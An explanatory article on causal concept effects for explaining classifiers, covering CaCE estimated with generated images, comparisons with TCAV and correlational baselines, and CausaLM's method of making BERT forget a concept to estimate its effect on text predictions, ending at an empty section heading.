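# Causal concept effect (CaCE) and CausaLM: measuring how much a concept changes a model's prediction

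## Confounded concepts and the definition of the causal concept effect

The causal concept effect (CaCE) measures how much a property that people can name, such as the presence of a car in a photograph, changes the output of a machine-learning classifier. It is the average difference between the classifier's output with the property present and with it absent, while everything else in the input stays the same. Goyal, Shalit and Kim defined it for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), and later researchers extended it to text. CaCE is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to explain why trained models give the outputs they do.

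Their motivating example is a classifier that recognises bicycles. Suppose cars and bicycles appear together so often in its training photographs that their correlation is 0.8, but the photographs are varied enough, and the classifier powerful enough, that it learns to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of a photograph then barely changes its "bicycle" score. But someone who only compares scores with the contents of the photographs will find that those with cars tend to score high, and may wrongly conclude that cars help explain the classifier's predictions.

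Goyal and colleagues worry more about the opposite case. A medical classifier might really depend on the lighting in the X-ray room, and a hospital would want to know that before using it. A method that uses only correlations can't easily distinguish lighting that affects the prediction from lighting that happens to accompany the disease.

In this literature, a concept is a property whose meaning people share, such as "contains a car", "night time" or "brightness above some threshold". A single pixel is not a concept. A local explanation uses concepts (or pixels) to account for the output on one input, while a global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour over a whole class or data set. Goyal and colleagues designed CaCE for global explanations because they think correlated concepts distort these most. For a single image, the pixels determine the output, so changing a few pixels and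 rerunning the classifier shows exactly how those pixels affect it. A summary of thousands of images also reflects which concepts tend to occur together in them.

### TCAV

They were arguing against TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a global method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Been Kim is also an author of the CaCE paper. TCAV works inside the neural network, where each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, that can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions.

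To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the striped side.

Now write a(x) for the activations of an image x, and h for the rest of the network, which computes the zebra score from them. The sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative

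S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

or in words, the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny step along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Since any random pile of pictures also yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test rejects an average score of 0.5. The score counts signs and discards sizes. A TCAV score of 1.0 means that the zebra score rises for every zebra image, by a lot or by a hair.

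TCAV did well in its own controlled test. Kim and colleagues wrote captions such as "cab" onto photographs, some of them wrong, and trained four networks with different rates of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to see which networks still classified correctly, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. However, they had built the caption concept from captions over scrambled pixels, so its examples contained no recognisable cab. Concepts are harder to separate in ordinary photographs. If most of an analyst's pictures of cars also contain bicycles, v will point partly towards bicycles.

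### Interventions and counterfactuals

The car example requires notation that distinguishes editing the cars out of photographs from looking only at photographs without cars, and probability theory alone has none. According to *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009), correlation and regression can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, but effect, intervention and confounding cannot. A statistical test on observed data therefore cannot detect confounding without assumptions about what causes what.

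A structural causal model states those assumptions as equations, one for each variable, giving the way it arises from its causes and from independent noise. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. Let L be a person's education and motivation, A be 1 if the person enrols and 0 if not, and Y be later employment:

L = f₁(e₁)

A = f₂(L, e₂)

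Y = f₃(L, A, e₃)

The e's are noise terms for everything the model leaves unexplained. L enters the equations for both A and Y because motivated people enrol more often and also find jobs more often, whether or not they are trained. This is confounding, and it biases a direct comparison of people who enrolled with people who didn't. With a classifier, confounding means that two concepts occur together in the data, so one seems to cause a prediction that is actually caused by the other.

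Pearl's do-operator expresses an intervention. Writing do(A = 1) deletes the equation for A, puts the constant 1 in its place and leaves the other equations alone. Everyone enrols, including those who would never have signed up. With E standing for the average over the population, the average treatment effect is

E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)]

By contrast, E[Y | A = 1] averages only over the people who chose to enrol.

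A counterfactual concerns one individual, given what actually happened. An example is whether this person, with the same noise terms, would have found a job without the programme. The answer can differ sharply from the average effect. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which you win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, call heads, and lose. Calling heads instead of tails makes no difference on average, but on that flip you would have won $10,000 by calling tails.

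Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the programme, so studies of people mostly estimate average effects. A classifier, however, can be run on both versions of an image, and the difficulty is obtaining the second version.

### The definition

Goyal and colleagues apply this machinery to images. Let C be the concept under study, equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, let C₁ to Cₖ be the other concepts, and let I be the image:

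(C, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(e₁)

I = g(C, C₁, …, Cₖ, e₂)

output = f(I)

All the concepts come out of the same noise e₁, which is what allows them to be correlated. The noise e₂ covers whatever the concepts leave open, such as the exact camera angle. The output depends on the image alone, so a concept can reach it only through the pixels. We have f and can run it at will. Nobody has g, the process by which the world and a camera turn concepts into pixels. The causal concept effect is then

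CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

which is an average treatment effect with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. If the output is a probability, CaCE lies between −1 and 1, and a value of 0.3 means that putting the concept in raises the probability by 0.3 on average. The average may run over any set of images the analyst cares about, for instance only the ones the classifier gets wrong, so the number describes a classifier on a population. Effects can also cancel: a concept that raises half the scores and lowers the other half equally has a CaCE of zero.

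The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) measures the effect of changing a concept in a single input. It is the model's output on a counterfactual input, where one concept is changed and the noise is kept the same, minus its output on the original input. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) treat CaCE as the quantity that global explanations should estimate and ICaCE as the quantity that local explanations should estimate.

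The causal concept effect is an effect on a model's prediction, not on the world the model describes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) stresses the difference between a prediction and the attribute it predicts. The image always causes the prediction but hardly ever causes the attribute. For example, a car in an image may raise the model's score for "bicycle" even though cars don't cause bicycles to be there.

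### Changing one concept alone

The definition assumes that one can change C while C₁ to Cₖ stay the same. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when concepts exclude one another. For example, changing a person's hair from black to blond also removes the concept "black hair". Treating hair colour as a single concept with several values avoids this problem, but "the effect of blond hair" must then specify which colour blond replaces. Toker and colleagues use a definition that specifies both the original value and the new one.

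Concepts that cause one another are harder to handle, because the effect of a concept can be defined in two ways. Bjøru and colleagues work with face attributes that include "young" and "gray hair". If you change a person's age but keep the hair colour fixed, you measure only the direct effect of age. If you let the hair change as it would with age, you measure the total effect. For a classifier whose output depends only on grey hair, both values are correct even though the direct effect of age is zero and the total effect is not.

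Some later papers measure direct effects and others measure total effects. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures direct effects on a large language model's answers, on the ground that a model's explanation ought to mention the concepts that directly influenced its answer. Toker and colleagues measure total effects by letting a change in one concept spread to every concept downstream of it. Two papers can therefore use "causal concept effect" for different quantities, so their numbers may not be comparable.

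### ConExp and the coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues compare CaCE with a correlational baseline, ConExp (for conditional expectation), which is the same formula without the do-operator:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

The non-causal estimate of a concept's effect is the mean output on inputs that have the concept minus the mean output on inputs that lack it. This estimate can differ greatly from the causal concept effect, as the simplest data set in the CaCE paper shows. Each image contains one horizontal or vertical bar, which is red or green. The classifier predicts the bar's orientation, and colour is the concept under study.

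Suppose there are 100 horizontal and 100 vertical bars, each red or green, and that 90 of the horizontal bars and 10 of the vertical ones are red. A perfect classifier that is not influenced by colour gives "horizontal" a score of 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical bar. Its mean score is 0.9 on the 100 red bars, because 90 of them are horizontal, and 0.1 on the 100 green bars, because 10 of them are horizontal. ConExp is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An intervention that paints all 200 bars red gives a mean score of 0.5, because half of the bars are horizontal. Painting them all green gives the same mean, so CaCE is 0.

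There is also a way to reach 0 without paint, which is to compare like with like. Among horizontal bars, red and green ones both score 1, and among vertical bars both score 0, so colour makes no difference within either group. In general, with K for the other concepts,

E[f(I) | do(C = c)] = Σₖ E[f(I) | C = c, K = k] · P(K = k)

Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. ConExp uses the same averages within groups but weights them by P(K = k | C = c), the mix of other concepts that accompanies C, and the whole 0.8 comes from those weights. The adjustment is correct only if K includes every concept that confounds C, which nobody can guarantee for photographs. It also needs examples of every combination of C and K. If all horizontal bars were red, there would be no green horizontal bars to average over, and we could measure the effect only with an intervention.

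Goyal and colleagues trained a real network on bars with the 90/10 split and computed the effect by recolouring the test images. They found a CaCE of zero, while the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. When colours were balanced across the two classes, CaCE was again zero and TCAV also showed no effect of colour, so the correlation in the data seems to have caused the high score. The contrast between 1.0 and 0 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, since TCAV counts signs and its neutral value is 0.5. A sensitivity to colour too small to show up in CaCE could in principle produce a score of 1.0. Still, a user would be badly wrong to conclude from that score that colour drives this classifier.

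In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) later showed how this can happen. They trained networks on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes. One class was "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. When all combinations were equally common, only stripes and triangles got high TCAV scores. When red appeared only on triangles, red got a high score too. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have been using red, although this test would miss an effect too small to change any decision. The concept vector for red had turned towards the vector for triangle, so the score for red included the effect of triangles.

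*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept vectors often separate their examples accurately while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), scores of this type still include the contribution of correlated concepts. Kim herself seems to accept the criticism, since Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe TCAV as capturing an associative relation and CaCE a causal one.

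Adding a plausible bicycle to a photograph is much harder than recolouring a bar, so Goyal and colleagues used image generators to estimate CaCE. Changing a concept in text is harder still, because a single concept may be spread over many words.

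## Estimating the effect with generated images, 2019–2020

Backdoor adjustment gives the right answer for coloured bars, but Goyal and colleagues ruled it out for natural images because too many possible confounders are unlabelled. Adjusting for the pixels doesn't help either, because two photographs with identical pixels can't differ in whether they show a car. The comparison needs an image that nobody took, so Goyal and colleagues trained a neural network to generate it.

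### The conditional variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. In the conditional version both networks also receive labels, here the concept c and the class l. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, give the quantity that training maximises, which in this notation is

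E[log p(I | z, c, l)] − β · KL(q(z | I, c, l) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image I. In the second, q is the distribution over z that the encoder outputs for that image, p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution, KL measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Storing information in z increases the penalty, while using the labels c does not. The network therefore does best if it takes a bar's colour from c and uses z only for what the labels don't specify, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

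If training goes well, the decoder, written ĝ(z, c, l), can stand in for g, the unknown process that turns concepts into pixels. Goyal and colleagues derive two estimates from the decoder.

Dec-CaCE uses the decoder alone. Draw a random z, pick a class label, and decode twice, once with c = 1 and once with c = 0. Run both images through the classifier f, subtract, and average over many draws:

Dec-CaCE = E[f(ĝ(z, 1, l)) − f(ĝ(z, 0, l))]

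In EncDec-CaCE, the encoder infers z from a real image and its labels. The decoder then generates a second image from that z, the same class label and the opposite value of the concept. The classifier's score for the image with the concept minus its score for the image without it estimates the individual effect (ICaCE). An analyst can average these estimates over any set of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

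In one example, Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell women from men using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. They selected the photographs so that 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore eyeglasses. The classifier gave one test face with glasses a "woman" score of 0.88 and the decoded version without glasses 0.40, so the estimated effect for that face is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48. For a classifier trained on a 60/40 selection, another face's score fell from 0.94 to 0.92, an effect of 0.02.

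Both methods hold the class label fixed. This is right for the bars, because the colour changes and the orientation stays the same. But suppose the class is a disease and the concept is the patient's age, which raises the risk of the disease. With the diagnosis fixed, the generated X-ray can show only the effects of age that don't come through the disease, so the estimate leaves out the rest of age's total effect. Features other than the class can also change along with the concept. For example, a face's hair length has no label in this setup, so the decoder can change it too.

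### Results on four data sets

For three of the data sets, Goyal and colleagues controlled how the images were made, so they could change the concept directly and compute a reference effect. One data set contains the red and green bars described earlier. In Colored-MNIST, the class is a handwritten digit and the concept is its colour, which varies around a typical colour for each digit. A small spread σ means colour and digit are strongly correlated. COCO-Miniplaces contains photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object such as a dog pasted in, and the concept is that object.

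For CelebA, the concept is blond hair and the classifier separates women from men. Nobody can intervene on the faces in this dataset, so the reference comes from a second image generator, which *StarGAN* (2017) introduced.

In the table, 99/1 means that the concept appears in 99% of one class and 1% of the other.

| Data set | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
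| Bars, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colored-MNIST, σ = 0.02 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.16 |
| COCO-Miniplaces, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| CelebA, blond hair, 99/1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1 |

At 60/40 the bar classifier does not use colour, and the ConExp of 0.21 is about what the mix of bars produces by itself (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). At 99/1 the classifier uses colour, with an effect of 0.58. A correlation in the training data may or may not make a classifier rely on the concept, and an estimator is useful only if it can distinguish the two cases. Dec-CaCE can do so here, coming within about 0.06 of the reference on every split of the bars and of COCO-Miniplaces, while ConExp is too high on all of them.

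The Colored-MNIST numbers look small because they are on a different scale. Goyal and colleagues average the absolute change over all ten class probabilities. A complete switch from one digit to another changes two of those probabilities by 1, so the maximum is 2/10 = 0.2, and 0.094 is nearly half of it. Both estimates stay within 0.005 of the reference at all seven values of σ that Goyal and colleagues tried, whereas ConExp is 1.6 to 2.1 times too large. Estimates from a generator with a convolutional encoder, a type designed for images, were 8–49% closer to the reference than those from a generator with a simpler encoder.

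EncDec-CaCE does much worse on the other two data sets with a known answer. It underestimates the strong effects by roughly half, giving 0.30 instead of 0.58 for bars and 0.345 instead of 0.694 for COCO-Miniplaces. On bars with a 99/50 split, it gives 0.04 when the reference is 0.39, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the classifier hardly uses colour.

A likely reason is that z still carries some of the concept, so a decoder that receives "red" from z and "green" from c may only partly change the colour. Monteiro and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the latent vector is independent of the labels. They had a similar problem when they edited smiles in CelebA faces with a larger VAE that had 42 latent variables. When they inferred all 42 from the photograph, the face stayed close to the original but the edit often failed. When they inferred only 8, the edit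 worked better (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.93 instead of 0.85), but an edit that should have changed nothing altered the image nearly six times as much as it did with all 42.

Dec-CaCE avoids this conflict because its z doesn't come from any photograph. However, it measures the classifier's behaviour on generated images, which may not resemble the images the classifier will be used on.

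COCO-Miniplaces is also an easier test than it looks, because the object is always the same cut-out, at the same size and in the same place. Good results on it don't show that a VAE could add a plausible bicycle to a street. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they were the two most easily confused classes. When classes were easy to tell apart, classifiers tended to ignore the object and the true effect was zero.

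### Two diagnostic tests

Most real data sets have no reference effect, so Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. For the positive check, they treat the class label as the concept. Turning a 3 into a 7 should change a digit classifier's output about as much as anything can, and on Colored-MNIST the average effect was 0.152, where the maximum is 0.2. For the null check, they attach a random dummy label to half of the images. This label is unrelated to the pixels, so its effect should be zero, and they measured 0.003.

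The paper acknowledges that failing a check suggests the estimate is badly wrong, but passing doesn't make it correct. Passing is weak evidence because neither check involves two correlated concepts. The dummy label is random, so it isn't correlated with any concept the generator could confuse it with. The positive check shows that the digit changed, but not whether something else changed with it.

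Monteiro and colleagues trained VAEs on coloured digits whose hue depended on the digit, then requested a different digit with the same hue. The generated images showed the requested digit 95–99% of the time, so these models would probably pass the positive check. But the hue was off by 10–14% of the colour scale, compared with 1.3–1.5% for VAEs trained on digits whose hue was independent of the digit.

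Goyal and colleagues also report the two checks only for Colored-MNIST, where comparison with the reference effect had already shown that both estimates were accurate. Reporting whether EncDec-CaCE passes them on the bars, where its estimate is off by half, would have been more informative.

### Can the generator be trusted?

People estimate CaCE because concepts are confounded in their data, but they then train the generator on data with the same confounding. The hue experiment points to this problem, which is arguably the central weakness of the approach.

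If blond people in the training photographs mostly have long hair, flipping the "blond" label may also lengthen the hair. The estimated effect of blond hair then includes the classifier's response to long hair, so the same correlation that biases ConExp biases this estimate too.

The severity of this problem depends on whether the training data includes rare combinations of colour and class. Monteiro and colleagues gave 1% of their digits a random colour and resampled the training data so that hue and digit were independent, and the VAEs' hue error fell to 2–3%. Without the randomly coloured digits, the same resampling left an error of 6–8%. Like backdoor adjustment, a generator therefore needs some examples of the rare combinations, such as green horizontal bars.

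In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues report that only about 4% of the men in CelebA have blond hair, and find that counterfactuals get harder to generate as confounding grows. *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets* (2019) describes this problem in AttGAN, a face editor meant to change only the requested attribute. AttGAN's developers had complained that earlier models turned men into women when asked for blond hair, but AttGAN's own blond edit added long hair and blue eyes. Such an edit would probably inflate the estimated effect of hair colour on a classifier that separates women from men.

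*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) proves that images and their labels almost never determine what the counterfactual image would be, even when the causal relations between the concepts are known. Different causal models can produce the same images but imply different edits, so more data of the same kind won't necessarily solve the problem. The proof applies most directly to EncDec-CaCE, which needs the counterfactual of a particular image. Backdoor adjustment can recover an average effect without the counterfactual of each image, wherever its conditions hold.

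The same doubts apply to the CelebA reference effect, because StarGAN learned from CelebA too. Goyal and colleagues relied on StarGAN because its blond edits look realistic, and in the user study in *StarGAN* it won 66.2% of the votes for changing hair colour. But a realistic edit may still change more than one thing. *RelGAN* (2019), which presents a rival editor, includes an example in which StarGAN's change of hair colour makes a woman look unhappy. *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (2024) instead reports that StarGAN left unrelated attributes alone but didn't fully change the ones it was supposed to. Incomplete edits would make the reference effect too small.

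In the last row of the table, EncDec-CaCE agrees with the StarGAN reference to within about 0.01 on all five CelebA splits, although it missed half of the effect on bars and COCO-Miniplaces. However, Goyal and colleagues also computed the reference by the EncDec procedure: they used StarGAN to edit each real photograph and subtracted the edited version's score from the original's. The agreement therefore shows only that the two generators give similar estimates. If both change the photographs too little, the true effect is larger than either estimate, and Dec-CaCE, which is higher on every split, could be the better one.

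### Newer image editors

Image generators have become much better since 2020, but they still make unwanted changes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. A setting called guidance pushes the image towards the requested labels, and turning it up strengthened all the labels at once. Asking for a smile also made a face look older and added glasses. The paper's remedy gives separate weights to the attributes that should change and those that should stay the same. In chest X-rays edited to change the patient's sex, this reduced the unwanted shift in other attributes from 10.7 points to 0.6 on a measure of how well a classifier detects them. The remedy needs labels for the attributes it protects, so an unlabelled confounder can still change.

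Another option is to check every edit. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses current image editors such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, marks the region that should change, and requires enough change inside that region and little outside it. This check would catch glasses added during a hair edit, but it might miss an unintended change of hairstyle inside the marked region.

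Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, only remove concepts from images. A multimodal language model lists the concepts in an image, a segmentation model outlines each one, and an inpainting model fills the gap left when it is removed. The estimated effect is the fall in the classifier's confidence. This comes close to the experiment needed in the bicycle example, since it can erase the cars from a photograph without a generator trained on concept labels. Researchers still need a generator to change attributes such as hair color or the lighting in an X-ray room.

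Amir Feder became an author of the CaCE paper with its February 2020 version. He then led the work on CausaLM, which estimates concept effects in text without generating counterfactual texts.

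## CausaLM: making a text model forget a concept, 2020–2021

A concept can't be painted out of a newspaper article like an object in an image. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an article about a State of the Union address by Donald Trump and a classifier that labels such articles positive or negative. The classifier's prediction may depend on adjectives such as "masterful" and "petty", or on the presence of Trump. Liberal commentators tend to choose harsher adjectives when writing about conservative politicians, so the two concepts occur together. Simply comparing articles with and without Trump could therefore make a classifier that relies only on adjectives look politically biased.

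The direct test would use the same article written about somebody else. In 2020, Feder and colleagues rejected two ways to get such an article. Having people rewrite every article by hand is slow and expensive, and text generators at the time struggled to write realistic text, let alone text that differed from a given article in only one concept. Deleting Trump's name wouldn't be enough, because a classifier could probably still identify him from the rest of the article.

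CausaLM leaves the text alone and changes its representation, the list of numbers that a language model computes from the text and passes to a classifier. If the representation no longer carries a concept, the classifier can't use that concept, even if the text still expresses it.

### Training BERT to forget

The language model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word of a text into a vector of 768 numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Google trained it on books and Wikipedia to predict hidden, or "masked", words and whether one sentence follows another. Developers normally then train a small classifier on these vectors for their task.

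Feder and colleagues add a stage in between, where BERT continues its two exercises on the classifier's training texts and gets two more. One concerns the treated concept, which BERT should forget. The other concerns a control concept, which is correlated with the treated one and which BERT should keep. Training minimises

L = L_mlm + L_nsp + L_cc − λ · L_tc

where each L on the right is an average error over the training texts. L_mlm is the error in guessing masked words and L_nsp the error in guessing whether sentences follow each other. These two terms keep BERT a working language model. L_cc is the error in predicting the control concept, in this example the political orientation of the politician. L_tc is the error in predicting the treated concept, and its minus sign rewards BERT for making that prediction fail. The constant λ sets the weight of forgetting, and Feder and colleagues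 used λ = 1 without tuning it.

For adjectives, the treated-concept exercise masks all the adjectives in a text and an equal number of other words. A small classifier then guesses from BERT's vectors whether each masked word is an adjective. Random guessing would be right half the time.

If training minimised L over every parameter, the small classifier could lower L by learning to guess badly, and BERT would not have to forget anything. CausaLM avoids this with gradient reversal. In ordinary training, a correction signal called the gradient passes backwards through the network, and every parameter moves in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient reversal adds a layer between BERT and the small classifier that passes the vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. The small classifier therefore gets better at detecting adjectives, while BERT changes to make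 them harder to detect.

The training exercise doesn't quite fit the concept. BERT's usual procedure masks about 80% of the selected words, so BERT mostly learns to discard clues that a masked word is an adjective. It is trained less to ignore visible adjectives such as "lovely", which a sentiment classifier would respond to.

### TReATE

The estimate of the effect, TReATE (textual representation-based average treatment effect), requires two classifiers for the same task, one trained on ordinary BERT and the other on the altered BERT. Both classify every test text. Write z(x) for the class probabilities that the first assigns to text x and z′(x) for those of the second. With n test texts,

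TReATE = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z′(xᵢ)‖

where the double bars mean adding up the absolute differences over all the classes. Feder and colleagues give an example with three classes. If one set of probabilities is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the other is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the difference is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

The largest possible value on this scale is 2. With two classes, the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" change by equal and opposite amounts, so an effect of 0.4 means that the probability of "positive" changes by 0.2.

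### Reviews and template sentences

Feder and colleagues tested TReATE on three concepts for which they could compute a reference effect. For adjectives, they combined reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances with film reviews from IMDb, and the classifier predicted whether a review was positive. The counterfactual is the same review without the words an automatic tagger marked as adjectives, so "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table". They acknowledge that some of the resulting sentences are ungrammatical.

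For gender and race, CausaLM introduced the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), which has 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. Each template has a slot for a person's name, and most also have one for an emotion word. The classifier predicts the mood of each sentence. Swapping the name and any gendered pronouns produces the counterfactuals. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the gender counterfactual uses "Dan" and "he", and the race counterfactual uses "Nia", which the corpus lists as an African American name.

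Each data set has three versions, which differ in how strongly the concept correlates with the label. In the balanced version of the gender data, names are random. In the gentle version, 90% of the joyful sentences and half of the others have women's names. In the aggressive version, the shares are 90% and 10%. For adjectives, the gentle version leaves out the negative reviews with the most adjectives, and the aggressive version also leaves out the positive reviews with the fewest. The correlation between adjectives and the label is 0.056 in the balanced version, 0.400 in the gentle version and 0.760 in the aggressive version.

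The table also includes ConExp, the correlational baseline, and INLP, an erasure method.

| Concept and version | Reference effect | TReATE | ConExp | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives, gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
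| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

TReATE is never more than 0.039 from the reference, and it separates classifiers that rely heavily on a concept from those that hardly use it. Its relative error is large where the effect is small. For balanced race data, TReATE is more than three times the reference.

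### The comparison with INLP

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It erases a concept from finished vectors without retraining the language model. First, train a linear classifier to predict the concept, say gender, from the vectors. If w is the vector of its weights, replace every x by

x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the component of x that this classifier used. Another linear classifier can often still find gender in what remains, so the procedure repeats until none can. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. But a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so INLP hides a concept only from linear classifiers.

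In the table, INLP estimates an effect of 0.014 as 0.591. Feder and colleagues suggest that it overestimates because it doesn't protect control concepts, so it may erase other information along with race. However, they also changed the classifier. With INLP they used logistic regression on a single summary vector for the whole sentence, while the classifier on ordinary BERT also received the vectors of the individual words. Those two classifiers would probably disagree on many sentences even if INLP had erased nothing. The comparison lacks a run with the same logistic regression and no erasure, so the INLP column is only weak evidence about erasure as a method.

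### Whether BERT forgot

Most users will have no reference effect, so Feder and colleagues propose two checks that don't need one. For the forgetting check, they train a new classifier to predict the treated concept from the altered BERT. Some classifiers were almost 100% accurate with ordinary BERT. With the altered version, accuracy was only slightly above chance for gender and adjectives, and somewhat higher for race and topics. For the control check, they do the same with the control concept, and accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points.

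Training a new classifier is important for CausaLM's forgetting check. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used adversarial training to hide facts about a text's author, such as demographic group. The classifier trained against the encoder ended up at chance, but a new one trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better. CausaLM's check would catch this kind of failure if the new classifier is strong enough, but it can't rule out that another type of classifier would recover more information.

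Feder and colleagues also trained classifiers on the aggressive data and tested them on the balanced data, which arguably gives better evidence of forgetting. A classifier that had learned to associate women's names with joy should do badly there. With the altered BERT, accuracy rose from 0.924 to 0.971 for gender, from 0.922 to 0.970 for race and from 0.750 to 0.793 for adjectives. The largest gain, from 0.584 to 0.742, came when the concept was a review's topic. A version of BERT trained further on the same texts, but only to predict masked words, did slightly worse than ordinary BERT in all four cases, so the gains don't come from the extra training.

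### An effect without a sign

TReATE takes absolute values for each text before averaging, so it can't show whether a concept raises or lowers a score. Suppose forgetting adjectives changes the probability of "positive" by +0.2 for one review and by −0.2 for another. Each review contributes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 over the two classes, so TReATE is 0.4, whereas averaging the signed changes first would give 0.

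Feder and colleagues define CaCE by averaging first and then taking absolute values, but they compute both TReATE and the reference effect by taking absolute values first and then averaging. The two sets of results can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the signed effects that Goyal and colleagues reported for coloured bars. Agreement between two unsigned averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shifts could have the same average size while going in different directions or affecting different texts.

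ConExp averages first. Adjectives push the prediction up for some reviews ("lovely") and down for others ("awful"), and these shifts can cancel in a difference between group means. The reference effect doesn't allow this cancellation, so ConExp will tend to be lower whether or not correlation distorts it. This may explain why ConExp is 0.010 for balanced adjectives when the reference effect is 0.397, and why it is mostly too low here after being too high on images.

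Cancellation doesn't explain the aggressive gender data, though. If the test set had 100 sentences for each of four moods, the sampling rule would put women's names in 90 of the joyful sentences and 30 of the other 300. An accurate classifier would then give "joy" a mean score of about 90/120 = 0.75 on the sentences about women and 10/280 = 0.04 on those about men. ConExp should therefore be at least 0.7, but the paper reports 0.057. Perhaps the test sentences weren't sampled as described. The entry for balanced race also seems to contain a misprint, since the value is 0.08 and its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.014. These problems make the column weak evidence of how badly correlational methods do on text.

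### Two classifiers instead of one

CaCE compares one classifier's predictions on two inputs, while TReATE compares the predictions of two classifiers on the same input. Classifiers trained separately will disagree a little even when neither uses the concept. TReATE uses absolute differences, which can't cancel, so every disagreement adds to the estimate.

Feder and colleagues define a control for this, TReATE(O, MLM), which replaces the altered BERT with a version trained only to predict masked words, not to forget anything. Its value would show how large TReATE gets without any deliberate forgetting, but no table in the paper includes it. According to a footnote, comparing this version with the altered one gave results "very similar" to those in the tables. That suggests the extra training isn't responsible for the estimates, but it doesn't show how large the chance disagreement is. All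 the experiments used a single random seed, and the confidence intervals reflect differences between texts, not between training runs.

The smallest estimates put a rough limit on chance disagreement, because they already include any that occurred. TReATE for race is 0.046 on the balanced data and 0.040 on the gentle data. In the topic experiments, the estimated effect of a book-related topic on reviews of electronics was 0.034. If chance disagreement is about this large elsewhere, it can't account for the estimate of 0.385 for adjectives. It could account for most of the race estimates on the balanced and gentle data, so a TReATE of 0.04 isn't enough to conclude that the classifier uses the concept.

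### Choosing the control concepts

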